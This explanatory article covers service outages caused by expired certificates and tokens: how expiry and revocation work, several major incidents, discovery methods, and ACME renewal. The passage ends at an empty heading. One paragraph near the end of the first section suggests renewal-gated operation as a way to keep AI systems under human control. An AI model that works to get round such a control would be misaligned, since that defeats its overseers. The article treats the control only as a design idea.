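# Outages caused by expired certificates and tokens

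## How an expiry date stops a working system

A certificate is a signed file that ties a name, such as a website's address, to a cryptographic key for a stated period. A token is a piece of data that grants its holder access to something, usually for a limited time. Both are credentials, a term that also covers keys, passwords and anything else a system uses to prove what it is or what it may do. An issuer grants and renews the credential, and a checker, such as a browser, a phone or another server, decides whether it is still valid. The credential expires when its end date passes. A correctly working checker then refuses it, even if nobody sends a message saying it has expired.

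A service can stop when nothing in it has broken. At 07:35 UTC on 26 December 2025, the certificates for many websites of Bazel, a Google tool for building software, expired. Nearly every Bazel build fetches something from those sites, and the tool now refused to fetch it. The outage lasted about 13 hours, according to Bazel's postmortem. EngFlow's *December 2025 Bazel Central Registry Outage* (2026) reproduces the long error message that users saw, which included the words "validity check failed".

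### What the files contain

RFC 5280, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), sets the rules for certificates on the internet, which use the X.509 format. A certificate contains a serial number, the issuer's name, the holder's name and public key, a validity field, and usually some extensions, such as the permitted uses of the key. The issuer, called a certificate authority (CA), signs all of this, including the dates, so a holder who changes the end date invalidates the signature.

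Every certificate must have a validity field, which consists of two times, notBefore and notAfter, written in Greenwich Mean Time to the second. The certificate is valid from notBefore through notAfter, inclusive. Under the standard, the issuer of a certificate for a device with no sensible end date sets notAfter to 99991231235959Z, the last second of the year 9999.

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015), a standard also known as RFC 7519, defines a common token format. A JSON Web Token is a short list of named statements, normally with a signature or a code computed from a secret key so that the checker can detect tampering. The "exp" statement gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The sample token in the standard has an "exp" of 1300819380, which is 18:43:00 UTC on 22 March 2011. A token is valid only before its "exp" time, so this one expires at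 exactly 18:43:00, whereas a certificate with the same notAfter would be valid for one more second. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the standard lets checkers allow a few minutes' leeway for clocks that disagree.

The larger difference is that "exp" is optional. A token without it has no end date of its own, and each application's developers have to decide whether to require one.

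### What the checker does with the date

Browsers and operating systems come with a limited list of root certificates, belonging to the CAs that their makers have chosen to trust. A CA seldom signs a website's certificate with its root key. It uses that key to sign an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate's key signs the website's. The resulting series of signatures, from the website's certificate up to a root that the checker already holds, is the chain of trust. When a browser connects, the server sends its own certificate and the intermediates, and the browser works down from the root:

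1. It reads the current date and time from its clock and picks the root at which the chain should begin.
2. It verifies the signature on the next certificate down, using the public key from the one above.
3. It compares the current time with that certificate's notBefore and notAfter.
4. It checks that the issuer has not cancelled the certificate and that the issuer's name matches the name on the certificate above.
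5. It takes the public key out of this certificate and repeats steps 2 to 4 one level lower, until it reaches the website's own.

If any certificate in a chain fails, the whole chain fails. When an intermediate certificate expires, every site that depends on it goes down, however new the site's own certificate is. Validation also depends on the device's clock. A device whose clock has fallen back to 1970 will reject nearly every certificate as not yet valid.

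The root certificate reaches the checker separately from the others, usually through a software update, and Cooper and colleagues leave it out of the path that the procedure examines. A program that follows the procedure exactly never checks the root's own expiry date, though many programs check it anyway.

Browsers enforce certificate expiry dates. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) tested standard browsers against a public collection of deliberately faulty certificates, including an expired one, and the browsers blocked the connections.

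### One certificate from issue to refusal

A certificate authority (CA) gave the full history of one small lapse in an incident report on the public bug tracker of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The CA ran a handful of test websites, which CAs keep so that software makers can try out the CAs' certificates. On 9 May 2026 it issued new 30-day certificates for these sites, with notAfter set to about 15:03 on 8 June.

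Until then every check passed. A browser would still have loaded the sites at 3:00 p.m. on 8 June, but would have refused at 3:10 p.m. The server would have sent the same file with the same signatures both times, and only the clock reading in step 1 would have changed.

The authority's outside monitoring raised no alarm because someone had set it to "ignore SSL errors", which include expired certificates. In the last days of June, the system restarted daily and tried to obtain new certificates. A command had changed in software it relied on, so the attempts failed and the system went back to its stored certificates, which had already expired. A routine monthly review uncovered the problem at about 22:00 on 1 July. The repair went in at 04:37 the next morning, the new certificates followed eight minutes later, and the sites were back at 04:47. They had been unusable for more than 23 days,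 less than seven hours of which came after the problem was found.

Few people depend on a test site, which is probably why nobody complained. Bazel's users noticed quickly and reported the failure on GitHub, Slack and a mailing list. Neither service showed any symptoms beforehand. An overloaded server slows down before it fails, but a certificate with one minute left works as well as a new one. In *The dangers of SSL certificates* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), the engineer Lorin Hochstein points out about Bazel that operators get no natural signal that expiry is near, and that it hits all users at once.

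### Why anyone puts up with end dates

Certificates expire mainly because private keys can be stolen. Someone who copies a website's private key can impersonate the site for as long as the certificate lasts, and the owner may never find out. In *Why ninety-day lifetimes for certificates?*, Aas (2015) defended the short lifetimes at Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, arguing that they limit the damage from stolen keys and certificates issued in error, and that they push operators to automate renewal. However, an automatic renewal can fail without anyone noticing.

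End dates also limit the use of credentials that were correct when issued but no longer are. Wilson (2025), in *Voting Period Begins*, describes a certificate as a record of the facts on the day it was issued. That record becomes less reliable with age, because domains change hands and a hosting company may keep a key after its customer has left. Wilson, of Apple, proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of website certificates in steps, from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), in which issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted the proposal.

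In all these cases, the certificate or token expires without the issuer having to contact whoever holds it. If it was stolen, the issuer doesn't need to find the thief or even know about the theft.

### Expiry against revocation

An issuer can also cancel, or revoke, a credential before its end date. If a credential is stolen, someone has to discover and report the theft, the issuer has to accept the report and publish the cancellation, and every checker has to receive it. In the original design, the issuer publishes a signed list of cancelled serial numbers at intervals. Cooper and colleagues note that notice of a cancellation may lag by an hour, a day or a week, depending on how often the list is published. In a later method, the checker asks the issuer about each certificate it encounters.

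When a browser asks whether a certificate has been revoked, it may get no answer. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* distinguishes "hard fail", where the browser then treats the certificate as invalid, from "soft fail", where it treats it as valid. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers use soft fail when they query the issuer. This is reasonable, because under hard fail an outage at the issuer's answering service would block every site that the issuer serves. But a thief who can intercept a victim's connection can often block the query too, so the browser accepts the stolen certificate. Wilson adds that issuers do not consistently revoke certificates on time, even when the rules require it and the affected certificates are known.

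The claim in *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, from ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, that revocation "doesn't work very well" is now too strong for desktop Firefox, though still fair for much else. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in the public logs of issued ones. Desktop Firefox has used this list since version 137 and updates it every 12 hours. Chrome's equivalent is sent out daily and holds about 1% of revocations, some 35,000 out of four million. Even in Firefox, revocation works only if the issuer revokes the certificate and the updated list reaches the browser, whereas the browser needs only a clock to enforce expiry.

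Revocation can also cause outages. In October 2026 the issuer GoDaddy revoked 403,643 certificates because of an error in its documentation, and *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) reported browser warnings on government sites that no attacker had touched. In a notice that appears in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026), the affected software company Etail Solutions told its customers that "no compromise of the certificate occurred" and that it was installing a replacement. The company had an explanation because somebody had decided to cancel its certificate and could say why. X.509 provides a code for the reason, with values such as "keyCompromise" and "cessationOfOperation", although Mozilla finds that issuers leave the reason unspecified in roughly half of revocations.

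### Silence means stop

Expiry has no reason code. The checker sees a date in the past, and many different histories lead to the same date.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions prevented Western issuers from taking payment from Russian websites, so they stopped renewing those sites' certificates, according to TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions*. During the US government shutdown of 2018 and 2019, by contrast, federal certificates lapsed without anyone deciding to stop renewing them. The shutdown affected about 800,000 staff, roughly half of whom were on forced leave. By January 2019, the internet monitoring firm Netcraft had counted more than 130 government domains with lapsed certificates, including one that belonged to the White House, according to SecurityWeek.

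Silicon UK's *US Government Shutdown Disrupts Security On .Gov Sites* describes a Justice Department site whose certificate expired on 17 December 2018. The site used a strict setting under which most browsers offer no way past the certificate warning, so visitors using those browsers could not reach it. The shutdown began five days later, on 22 December, so it can explain why nobody fixed the site but is unlikely to explain why the certificate expired.

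A browser rejects an expired certificate whether it belongs to a Russian bank or an American agency, because it cannot tell a refused renewal from a forgotten one. Any checker stops accepting a credential after its end date unless the issuer has renewed it. This rule is reliable against a thief because it doesn't depend on a message that the thief could block. It also causes outages when someone forgets to renew. Designers could let checkers accept credentials for a while after the end date, but a thief would get the same extra time.

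Expiry could also be used to control AI. Under renewal-gated operation, a system may run only while someone keeps renewing its permission, so the people in charge can stop it by doing nothing. But they could also stop it accidentally by missing a renewal, and the long public record of certificate outages shows how often that happens and how much damage it does.

### Where the work of renewal breaks down

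To keep such a system running, somebody has to know the expiry date, the renewal has to succeed, and the new credential has to go into use in time. Each of these steps has failed publicly. The first failed in December 2018, when a certificate expired in Ericsson software used by the British mobile network O2 and millions of O2 customers lost their data service. The CA's test sites failed at the last step, as did Microsoft Teams in February 2020.

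Finally, the machines that verify the new credential need accurate clocks, current software and up-to-date lists of trusted root certificates. When an old root certificate used by Let's Encrypt expired in September 2021, some older devices began rejecting websites whose own certificates had not expired. This failure is the hardest for an operator to repair because the machines that need the update usually belong to someone else.

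## Finding every expiry date before it arrives

Nobody can renew a certificate without knowing that it exists. O2 lost its data service on 6 December 2018 because of an expired certificate that it did not know it had. *O2 network outage* (2019), which closed the investigation by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives the fullest account of events in Britain. The same certificate stopped a Japanese network at almost the same time, and the Japanese records give more detail on how it did so.

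### The O2 outage

O2 used software called the SGSN-MME from Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker. The Serving GPRS Support Node (SGSN) handles data connections for phones on 2G and 3G, and the Mobility Management Entity (MME) does the same for 4G. Both track each phone's location and maintain its connection as it moves between masts. A phone that can't register with this software gets no data, even when every mast and cable is working.

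Ericsson's software contained a hardcoded certificate, meaning a developer had built it into the program instead of keeping it in a file that the operator could read and replace. When the certificate expired at 04:30, the software failed and O2's 2G, 3G and 4G data services went down. The outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of other companies that sell service over its network.

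O2's incident team was working on the problem within 20 minutes, but engineers took around 12 hours to find a working fix, which Ofcom attributed to the unusual cause. They then restored service in stages, because restoring everything at once could have overloaded the network and caused more failures. 2G and 3G data returned by 21:30. 4G began to return at 23:30 and was fully restored at 03:12 the next morning, almost 23 hours after the expiry. Some calls and texts also failed during the outage.

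Other details come only from press reports. ITPro's *O2 outage* reported that 32 million people were without data, including the other companies' customers, and that arrival times disappeared from London bus stops. Computer Weekly's *O2 outage highlights importance of software certificate audits* reported that several National Health Service trusts were also affected. According to ITPro, O2 intended to seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson. Some outlets put the claim as high as £100 million, which ITPro treated as speculation, and Ericsson declined to comment.

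### The same minute in Japan

At 13:39 in Tokyo, 04:39 in London, SoftBank, one of Japan's largest mobile operators, lost its 4G service nationwide. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018), issued the same day, relayed a report from Ericsson that the same software had failed simultaneously at carriers in 11 countries. Ericsson would not name them, according to iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*. Opensignal's *Multiple operators across the globe hit simultaneously by Ericsson network outage* (2018) examined hundreds of networks and found a sharp drop in 4G at only three operators: O2, SoftBank and Mobifone in Vietnam. Both counts could be right if the other carriers ran the faulty software on only some of their equipment.

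SoftBank's outage lasted 4 hours 25 minutes and affected about 30.6 million lines. Phones that lost 4G fell back to 3G, which then became congested too. In slides that the Japanese government later published, SoftBank explained what had happened inside its 4G switches, the machines that ran Ericsson's software:

1. A monitoring function in each switch checked the health of other functions, such as user management, over an encrypted connection that depended on the certificate.
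2. When the certificate expired, the encrypted connection failed and the monitoring function could no longer see what it was supposed to monitor.
3. The switch treated this as a system fault and restarted.

A restart could not help, because the certificate would still be expired. SoftBank had two centres, in the east and west of the country, and each could take over from the other. But both ran the same version of the software, so they failed together.

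SoftBank's engineers did not know about the expiry date, and alarms were coming from equipment all over the network, so they could not tell where the fault lay. They first suspected the transmission link between the two centres and spent about 20 minutes disconnecting parts of it, to no effect. They traced the fault to the switches at 15:54. At 16:22 they began loading the previous version of the software, which contained no certificate, and by 18:04 the whole country had service again.

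### Why testing missed it, and why Ofcom found no breach

O2's acceptance tests checked whether new software worked on the day of the test, when the certificate was still valid, so they found no problem. SoftBank was more cautious and ran the new version alongside the old one for six weeks in the spring of 2018, but it also saw nothing wrong.

British law required O2 to take all appropriate steps to protect the availability of its network, so far as possible. Ofcom holds that an operator can't escape this duty by buying from a supplier, so Ericsson's mistake did not by itself excuse O2. Ofcom examined how O2 had controlled the risk and found a contract with conditions for testing and acceptance, test procedures that it considered robust, named people responsible for risks, and a quick response on the day of the outage. Nobody had told O2 about the hardcoded certificate. Ofcom concluded that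 further precautions against this failure would not have been technically or commercially feasible, and closed the case.

The word "feasible" is open to question. By 10 December 2018, four days after the outage, SoftBank had made it a rule to test new software with a future date, so a mobile operator could use the technique. However, Ofcom was judging O2 against the state of the art in the industry, and the evidence supports Ofcom on that point. Japan's communications ministry (総務省) describes an emergency check of the country's three main mobile operators in its report on that year's telecoms accidents, *平成30年度電気通信事故に関する検証報告*. The ministry found that all three tested new software carefully and in several stages, but still urgently needed measures against expiry dates they could not see.

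An operator would find it harder to use the same defence today. Ofcom now expects operators to show that they have sought specific assurances from their suppliers. A supplier should have policies for using and managing certificates. For critical software, it should also check that its developers follow those policies, document any exceptions and have them reviewed at the right level, and test that the certificates will not bring the network down. Ofcom has also added questions about certificate expiry to its scheme for examining operators' resilience. According to a summary by the industry body Comms Council UK (2026), Ofcom's newer guidance covers how operators manage suppliers, with accountability from the board down, and Ofcom will use it as a starting point for enforcement.

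The Japanese rules are more concrete. In July 2019 the ministry added recommendations to its reliability standards. Operators' contracts should forbid suppliers to hardcode certificates in important software, so that operators can look up the expiry dates at any time. Operators should also keep several older versions of such software in reserve. When they install software that uses certificates, they should check the expiry dates and run the software with the clock set to a future date, such as the planned end of the equipment's service.

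### Whether an expired certificate was the root cause

Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), published on the day of the outage, traced the problem to two versions of the SGSN-MME and identified an expired certificate as the main issue, pending a full analysis. The root cause is arguably whatever kept people from acting on the expiry date, rather than the expiry itself, since the certificate expired as designed and the date had been fixed since before the software shipped.

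The minutes of the Japanese ministry's accident panel, *電気通信事故検証会議（第６回）議事要旨* (2019), offer a partial explanation. SoftBank told the panel that the certificate came with a function that Ericsson had added at someone else's request. A panel member pointed out that the certificate didn't need a short lifetime because no outside certificate authority had issued it, and guessed that the engineer responsible had not thought about the expiry date. According to the ministry's later report, only a subcontractor of the equipment maker could see the certificate, while the maker and the operator could not.

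The expiry cut off a country, but it might have done little or no harm if any one of three other conditions had been different. The switch restarted because a health check had failed. SoftBank later began working with the developer to restart it only for faults that threaten the service. Both centres ran the same software version, and the tests used only the present date.

The objection is largely right, though it can be taken too far. The switches recovered once SoftBank loaded a version without the certificate, which is strong evidence that the certificate caused the outage. "An expired certificate" was therefore the right diagnosis for restoring service that afternoon. It is much less useful for prevention, because an operator who takes it literally will replace only that certificate, when the next outage will probably come from a different one that is also missing from the list.

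### The Chromecast failure of March 2025

Google's Chromecast is a small device that plugs into a television and plays video chosen on a phone. On 9 March 2025, the second-generation model and a related device, Chromecast Audio, stopped working with Google's apps. The hardware had not failed. According to Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away*, unofficial apps such as the VLC media player could still use the devices.

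Google (2025) wrote in its updates that it had identified the cause of the Chromecast authentication errors, but did not name it. Android Authority's *Here's how you can fix Chromecast authentication errors before Google does* (2025) reported an explanation from Tom Hebb, a former Meta engineer. Before a Google app communicates with a Chromecast, it checks a chain of certificates to confirm that the device is genuine, and an intermediate certificate in that chain had expired. Cyber Security News reports that the certificate was valid from 12 March 2015 to 9 March 2025.

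Hebb also looked at a first-generation Chromecast and found that the corresponding certificate was valid for 20 years, which is why the older model outlived the newer one. Whoever chose ten years for the newer model may have had good reason to think the date didn't matter, because the code that checked these certificates in Chromium, the browser project on which Chrome is based, appears to have ignored expiry dates until other programmers changed it in 2016.

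Google began sending out a fix on 13 March. Owners who had tried a factory reset had to wait longer, because they needed a new version of the Google Home app to set up their devices again. That version reached all users on 20 March. The fix moved the devices to a certificate authority that expires in 2045, according to Bitdefender.

O2 could not see when the certificate that stopped its network would expire. Google, which issued the Chromecast certificate, could have checked its expiry date at any time in the ten years it was valid. An operator therefore needs to keep a record of the certificates it knows about and search for the ones it doesn't.

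### Where to look

**Public certificate logs** are the easiest place to start. The main browsers accept a certificate from a public authority only if the authority has entered it in public logs, which anyone can search by domain name. A search will turn up websites that a department set up years ago and forgot. But the logs don't show which certificates servers are using. Somebody may have already replaced a certificate that expires next week, or may not have installed a new one that appears in the log. The logs also normally don't include certificates that a company issues to itself for its own machines.

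**Network scans** fill part of this gap. A scanning program tries every address and port in a network, starts an encrypted connection wherever it can, and reads the certificate it receives. This shows which certificates are in use, whoever issued them. The program has to make the connections itself because TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption protocol, hides certificates from anyone who only listens to the traffic. Scans miss machines that are switched off or behind a firewall, and connections that never leave a machine. They also usually miss the certificates that programs present when they call other services, because those programs do not answer incoming connections.

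**Searches of code and firmware** can find a certificate before anyone installs the software. In text form, any search tool can find a certificate by the words "BEGIN CERTIFICATE" in its first line. In binary form, the two validity dates sit next to each other in a fixed format. For dates up to 2049, the field begins with the four bytes 30 1E 17 0D (in hexadecimal), followed by the start date in plain digits. The same search can also find tokens. A JSON Web Token normally starts with the letters "eyJ", and whoever finds one can decode it to read its "exp" time, if it has one. Compression or encryption hides these patterns, so the searcher may have to unpack the firmware first. The search will also return many certificates that the program never uses, such as test samples, and somebody has to sort them.

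Ofcom emphasised **written assurances from suppliers**. They are the only option for an operator with no access to the code, and they give it something to enforce if the supplier turns out to be wrong. But a supplier can only report what it knows. If O2 had asked about hardcoded certificates in 2018, Ericsson might have answered in good faith that there were none, because a subcontractor had put in the one that expired. It is better to ask for a list of every certificate in the product with its end date, including those in subcontractors' components, and the results of a test with the clock set to a future date.

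Suppliers can search for hidden expiry dates fairly quickly when asked. After the outage at SoftBank, its supplier looked for certificates with such dates. Checks of SoftBank's most important equipment were complete by 11 December, five days after the outage, and SoftBank had checked the rest by 27 December.

### Running a test system with its clock set forward

In the remaining method, the tester sets the clock forward on a copy of the system and checks whether it still works. This does not require anyone to find the certificate.

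1. Build a copy with the same software versions as the live system, and cut it off from the live network and from the servers that would correct its clock.
2. Replace every credential already on the list with a test version that will still be valid on the target date. Otherwise these will expire as well, and the failures that everyone expected will hide the one that nobody did.
3. Set every clock in the copy to the last day on which the software might still be in use.
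4. Restart the machines, run normal traffic through them, and leave them running for at least several hours.
5. If something fails, repeat the test with the date halfway between today and the target, and keep halving the interval until the day of the first failure is clear. For a span of ten years this takes about 12 runs.

The waiting time in step 4 matters because failures can be delayed. SoftBank's network failed at 13:39, nine minutes after the certificate expired, so a tester who set the clock forward and stopped after seeing the switch work could have passed the faulty software. Other programs check a certificate only when they start or open a new connection, and may run for weeks before detecting that it has expired.

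Whether the test finds anything depends on the date chosen. SoftBank had used the previous version of the software for ten months. It began installing the new version on 14 March 2018. If it had expected to use that version for ten months too, and so set the clock to January 2019, it would have found the fault about nine months before the outage.

The test will still miss some failures. A member of the Japanese panel suggested that software might misbehave only on one particular date, such as Christmas, and a test set to another date would not reveal this. The test also covers only the machines in the laboratory, so it misses certificates held by outside services. It needs repeating whenever the software that checks the certificates changes, because the result holds only for the version tested. Had Google run this test in 2015 with the Chromium code of the time, the Chromecast would have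 passed, because that code ignored the date. Many older 32-bit systems also cannot count time past January 2038, so a test of the new Chromecast certificates up to 2045 might fail for reasons unrelated to certificates.

The methods would have fared very differently against the two certificates.

| Method | O2's certificate | Chromecast's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Public logs | No, because no public authority issued it | Almost certainly not, because Google issued it for its own devices |
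| Network scan | Unlikely, because the connection ran inside the switch | Only with a scanner able to perform the apps' own check of the device |
| Code and firmware search | Yes for the subcontractor; uncertain for Ericsson or O2 | Yes |
| Supplier assurance | Only if Ericsson had questioned its subcontractor | Not relevant, because Google was its own supplier |
| Clock set forward | Yes, with any date after 6 December 2018 | Yes, but only once the apps had begun to check dates |

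The clock-forward test was the only method O2 could have carried out itself with a good chance of success. It is also the most expensive method because it needs a realistic copy of the system, so it makes sense to reserve it for software whose failure would stop the whole service and use the cheaper searches for everything else.

### What to write down

For each credential, the list should record the expiry date and the information needed to act on it: where the credential is, what stops working if it expires, who can issue a new one and who is responsible for installing it. That responsibility should belong to a role rather than a named person, because people may change jobs before the credential expires. For example, few of the people who dealt with the Chromecast failure in 2025 will still be in the same job when the replacement certificate expires in 2045.

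The list should also state how long each replacement takes, which determines when the first reminder should go out. A few days' notice may be enough if a program can renew the certificate automatically. Replacing a hardcoded certificate requires a new version of the software, and SoftBank took 43 days, from 14 March to 26 April 2018, to switch to the version that later failed. At that pace, a reminder 30 days before expiry would have come too late.

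## Renewing a certificate and putting the new one to use

An operator that knows when a certificate expires still has to put a new one into service before then. Microsoft failed to do this for Teams, its workplace chat and meeting program, which had more than 20 million daily users at the time. A certificate that Teams depended on expired on Monday 3 February 2020, at the start of the working day on the American east coast.

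### The Teams outage

TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft Teams suffers outage* (2020) has the fullest timeline. Users began reporting problems at about 08:50 Eastern time, and at 09:19 Microsoft said on Twitter that it was investigating. About an hour later, it announced that an authentication certificate had expired. It began replacing the certificate at 11:19, and most users could get back into Teams by midday. Many people could not sign in, and those already signed in also had trouble, according to Boston University's *Resolved* (2020), a log relaying Microsoft's updates.

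The sources disagree about when the outage ended, mainly because they define its end differently. TechRadar's *Microsoft Teams outage was caused by a really embarrassing oversight* puts its length at about three hours, ending when most users recovered at midday. Microsoft's final all-clear came much later, at 16:00 according to TechCentral.ie and at 21:27 GMT (16:27 Eastern) according to Tech Monitor (2020). The latter fits the 16:30 in the university's log. Some users may therefore have had problems for more than seven hours. The new certificate did not end the outage at once. According to the log, Microsoft still had to restart components and move some traffic to other infrastructure, because problems persisted in certain regions.

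Microsoft admitted that the certificate had expired and promised to review its "authentication certificate deployment and provisioning procedures". It did not explain what the certificate did, who should have renewed it or why no warning reached them. The press wrote that Microsoft forgot to renew it, and TechRadar noted that the company sells software that can warn of expiring certificates. Forgetting is the most likely explanation, but Microsoft's statements are also consistent with a failed automatic renewal or a new certificate that nobody installed.

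The phrase "authentication certificate" suggests a certificate that Microsoft's own systems used while signing people in. TechCentral.ie described it as the ordinary kind that identifies a website to a browser, but that is doubtful because an expired website certificate normally produces a browser warning.

### The steps of a renewal

The word "renewal" is slightly misleading, because nobody can extend a certificate. The issuer makes a new file with new dates, and the old one still expires on the day it always would have. The service is safe only once every machine has switched to the new file, which takes six steps:

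1. **Request.** The operator's software normally creates a new pair of keys and asks the issuer for a certificate covering certain names.
2. **Proof of control.** The operator shows that it controls those names, so that a stranger cannot get a certificate for someone else's website.
3. **Issue.** The issuer signs the new certificate and hands it over.
4. **Installation.** The operator copies the certificate, its private key and the intermediate certificates to every machine that answers to the name.
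5. **Reload.** The operator tells the server program to read the new files. Many programs read their certificate once, when they start, and then keep it in memory.
6. **Check from outside.** Somebody, or preferably another program, connects to the service as a user would and looks at the certificate that comes back.

The issuer takes part only in the first three steps, so it treats the renewal as successful once it has handed over the certificate.

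Even a new certificate can cause an outage if it is installed incorrectly. In July 2023, Microsoft's document-sharing service, SharePoint, had a short outage after a certificate for a German ".de" address was installed on servers for ".com" addresses. Microsoft said the outage lasted ten minutes, though others thought it was longer, according to *Root Causes 325* (2023), a podcast from Sectigo, which sells certificates. Leaving out the intermediate certificates is a more confusing mistake, because some browsers have a copy from an earlier visit to another site or fetch the missing one themselves. The site can therefore work for the engineer who installed the certificate but fail for other people's software.

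### How ACME automates the request

Most automatic renewal of website certificates uses the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME), a protocol that became an internet standard, RFC 8555, in 2019. Let's Encrypt was built around it. A program on the operator's side, the client, exchanges messages with the issuer's server:

1. The client creates an account key, registers it with the issuer and signs all its later messages with it.
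2. It places an order listing the names that the certificate should cover.
3. For each name, the issuer replies with a choice of challenges, each containing a random string.
4. The client joins that string to a hash, or short fingerprint, of its account key. It then publishes the result as a file at a fixed address on the website, under "/.well-known/acme-challenge/". Alternatively, it puts a hash of the result in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, in a record whose name begins with "_acme-challenge".
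5. The issuer fetches the file or record and checks that it matches.
6. The client sends a signing request, which contains the new public key and the names.
7. The issuer signs the certificate and the client downloads it.

The random string ensures the proof is fresh, since nobody could have published it before the order. The hash ties the proof to one account, so an attacker who sees the string cannot use the same file to get a certificate through another account.

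Either way of proving control can stop working between one renewal and the next. A new firewall rule may block the plain web connection that the issuer uses to fetch the file. For the DNS record, the client needs permission to edit the domain's entries, usually in the form of a token from the DNS provider. If that token expires, the certificate will expire some weeks later, and the engineers who investigate will be looking at the wrong credential. (Tokens have renewal problems of their own, which the next section takes up.)

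Operators who still renew certificates by hand will find it increasingly hard to keep up. The CA/Browser Forum is shortening certificate lifetimes in stages, and it is also reducing how long an issuer may rely on an earlier proof that the operator controls the domain. By March 2029 that limit will be ten days, so nearly every renewal will need a new proof.

The ACME protocol ends when the client downloads the certificate. The client and whoever configured it are responsible for installing the certificate and reloading the server. Certbot, a widely used client, can run a command the operator chooses after each successful renewal, and that command should reload the server. If nobody has set one, the new certificate stays on the disk while the server keeps using the old one.

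Failing to reload a server after renewing its certificate can go unnoticed for years. Suppose the client renews a 90-day certificate on day 60, and the operator restarts the server once a month to install updates. The restarts happen to load each new certificate before the old one expires. If someone postpones the updates for a few weeks, the old certificate can expire while the server is still using it, even though the log shows that every renewal succeeded.

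### When to renew

Operators commonly renew a certificate when two-thirds of its lifetime has passed. The remaining third, the repair margin, is the time available to fix a failed renewal.

| Lifetime | Renewal falls due after | Time left if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days, the current maximum for website certificates | 133 days | 67 days |
| 90 days, the usual lifetime at Let's Encrypt | 60 days | 30 days |
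| 47 days, the maximum from March 2029 | 31 days | 16 days |
| 160 hours, Let's Encrypt's "six-day" certificate | 107 hours | 53 hours |

Many operators wrote "renew 30 days before expiry" into their scripts, which renews a 90-day certificate when a third of its lifetime is left. The fixed number works badly for certificates with shorter lifetimes. The script would replace a 47-day certificate after only 17 days. A six-day certificate always has less than 30 days left, so the script would request a new one every time it ran, until it hit the issuer's request limit.

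Clients usually retry after a failed renewal. A client that runs twice a day gets about 60 attempts in the last 30 days of a 90-day certificate. That is plenty if the issuer is down for an afternoon, but retrying doesn't help if the cause is permanent, as it was for the certificate authority whose test sites failed in June 2026. Somebody then has to notice the failure, and a short certificate lifetime may leave little time for that. If the renewal of a six-day certificate first fails at 18:00 on a Friday, the certificate expires at 23:00 on Sunday.

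Renewing a certificate two-thirds of the way through its lifetime also relies on it staying valid until its end date. An issuer may have to revoke it early, as GoDaddy did in October 2026, and a client that checks only the date would not replace it in time. ACME Renewal Information (ARI), an extension standardised in 2025 as RFC 9773, lets the issuer advise clients when to renew.

The client requests a suggested renewal window for a certificate, which it identifies by its serial number and an identifier for the issuer's key. The issuer returns the start and end of the window and how long to wait before checking again, for example six hours. The client picks a random time within the window and renews then, or immediately if that time has already passed. An issuer that is about to revoke a certificate can therefore move the window into the past, and clients that check regularly will replace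 the certificate before it is revoked.

The random choice also helps prevent surges in requests. An issuer that has to replace a million certificates can set a wide window, so the requests arrive over a day or two instead of all in the same hour.

ARI is advisory, and clients receive it only if they request it. A client that can't get a response should fall back to the two-thirds rule. Otherwise, an outage of the issuer's ARI service could prevent renewals that would have worked.

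### New certificates that never reached the servers

On 22 February 2013, customers around the world lost encrypted access to Windows Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service, because its certificates had expired. Martin explained for Microsoft in *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate* that unencrypted connections still worked, but the outage also affected other Azure services that relied on the storage. Microsoft restored availability to above 99% by 01:00 Pacific time on 23 February, finished the repair at 20:00 that day, and offered credits to affected customers.

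Microsoft had renewed the certificates more than six weeks before the outage. About a week after the outage, Mike Neil, a general manager at the company, published a detailed account of the cause. Microsoft kept its certificates in an internal system called the Secret Store, which scanned them weekly and began warning the responsible team 180 days before expiry. The storage team received the warnings, and on 7 January it put three new certificates into the Secret Store and included them in an upcoming release of the storage software.

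The team did not mark the release as containing certificates with a deadline, and updates with higher priority went ahead of it. The release was still waiting at 12:29 Pacific time on 22 February, when the first of the old certificates expired. The others expired within minutes. The Secret Store had sent no further warning in those 46 days because it checked the certificates in its own database, which were new.

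Microsoft identified the certificates' expiry date, warned the right people and obtained replacements in time. But its alarm checked whether the team had obtained new certificates, not which ones the servers were presenting to users. Neil wrote that Microsoft would extend its monitoring to the live service.

The customer-support company Zendesk had a smaller outage of the same sort twelve years later. On 22 September 2025 it failed to process incoming email for customers on three of its "pods", groups of servers that each host a share of its customers. People saw messages that a certificate was expired or invalid, especially in Microsoft's Outlook. According to Zendesk (2025), the outage happened because someone had created a renewed certificate in an older system before 21 September, but the newer system, which supplied the mail servers' certificates, never received it.

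Zendesk's summary gives the times of the failure in both UTC and Pacific time, and the two don't match. By the UTC times, the failure ran from 03:59 to 12:44, or eight and three-quarter hours. Zendesk received only 29 support tickets about it, but that count is a poor measure of how much email went unprocessed.

Zendesk's repair is a good example to follow. Its engineers updated the certificate, restarted the system on all servers and then verified that each server was using the new one. Zendesk planned to copy certificates between the two systems automatically, look for the same weakness in its other applications and find out whether a recent change had broken the copying. It also planned alerts for certificates close to expiry. Those alerts will help only if they check the right system, because the older system already had a fresh certificate on the morning of the outage.

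Both companies had a gap between the place where they kept their certificates and the machines that used them. Automating the first three steps of renewal does not close that gap, and may make it easier to overlook, since nobody handles the new certificate and so nobody wonders where it went.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of 2026

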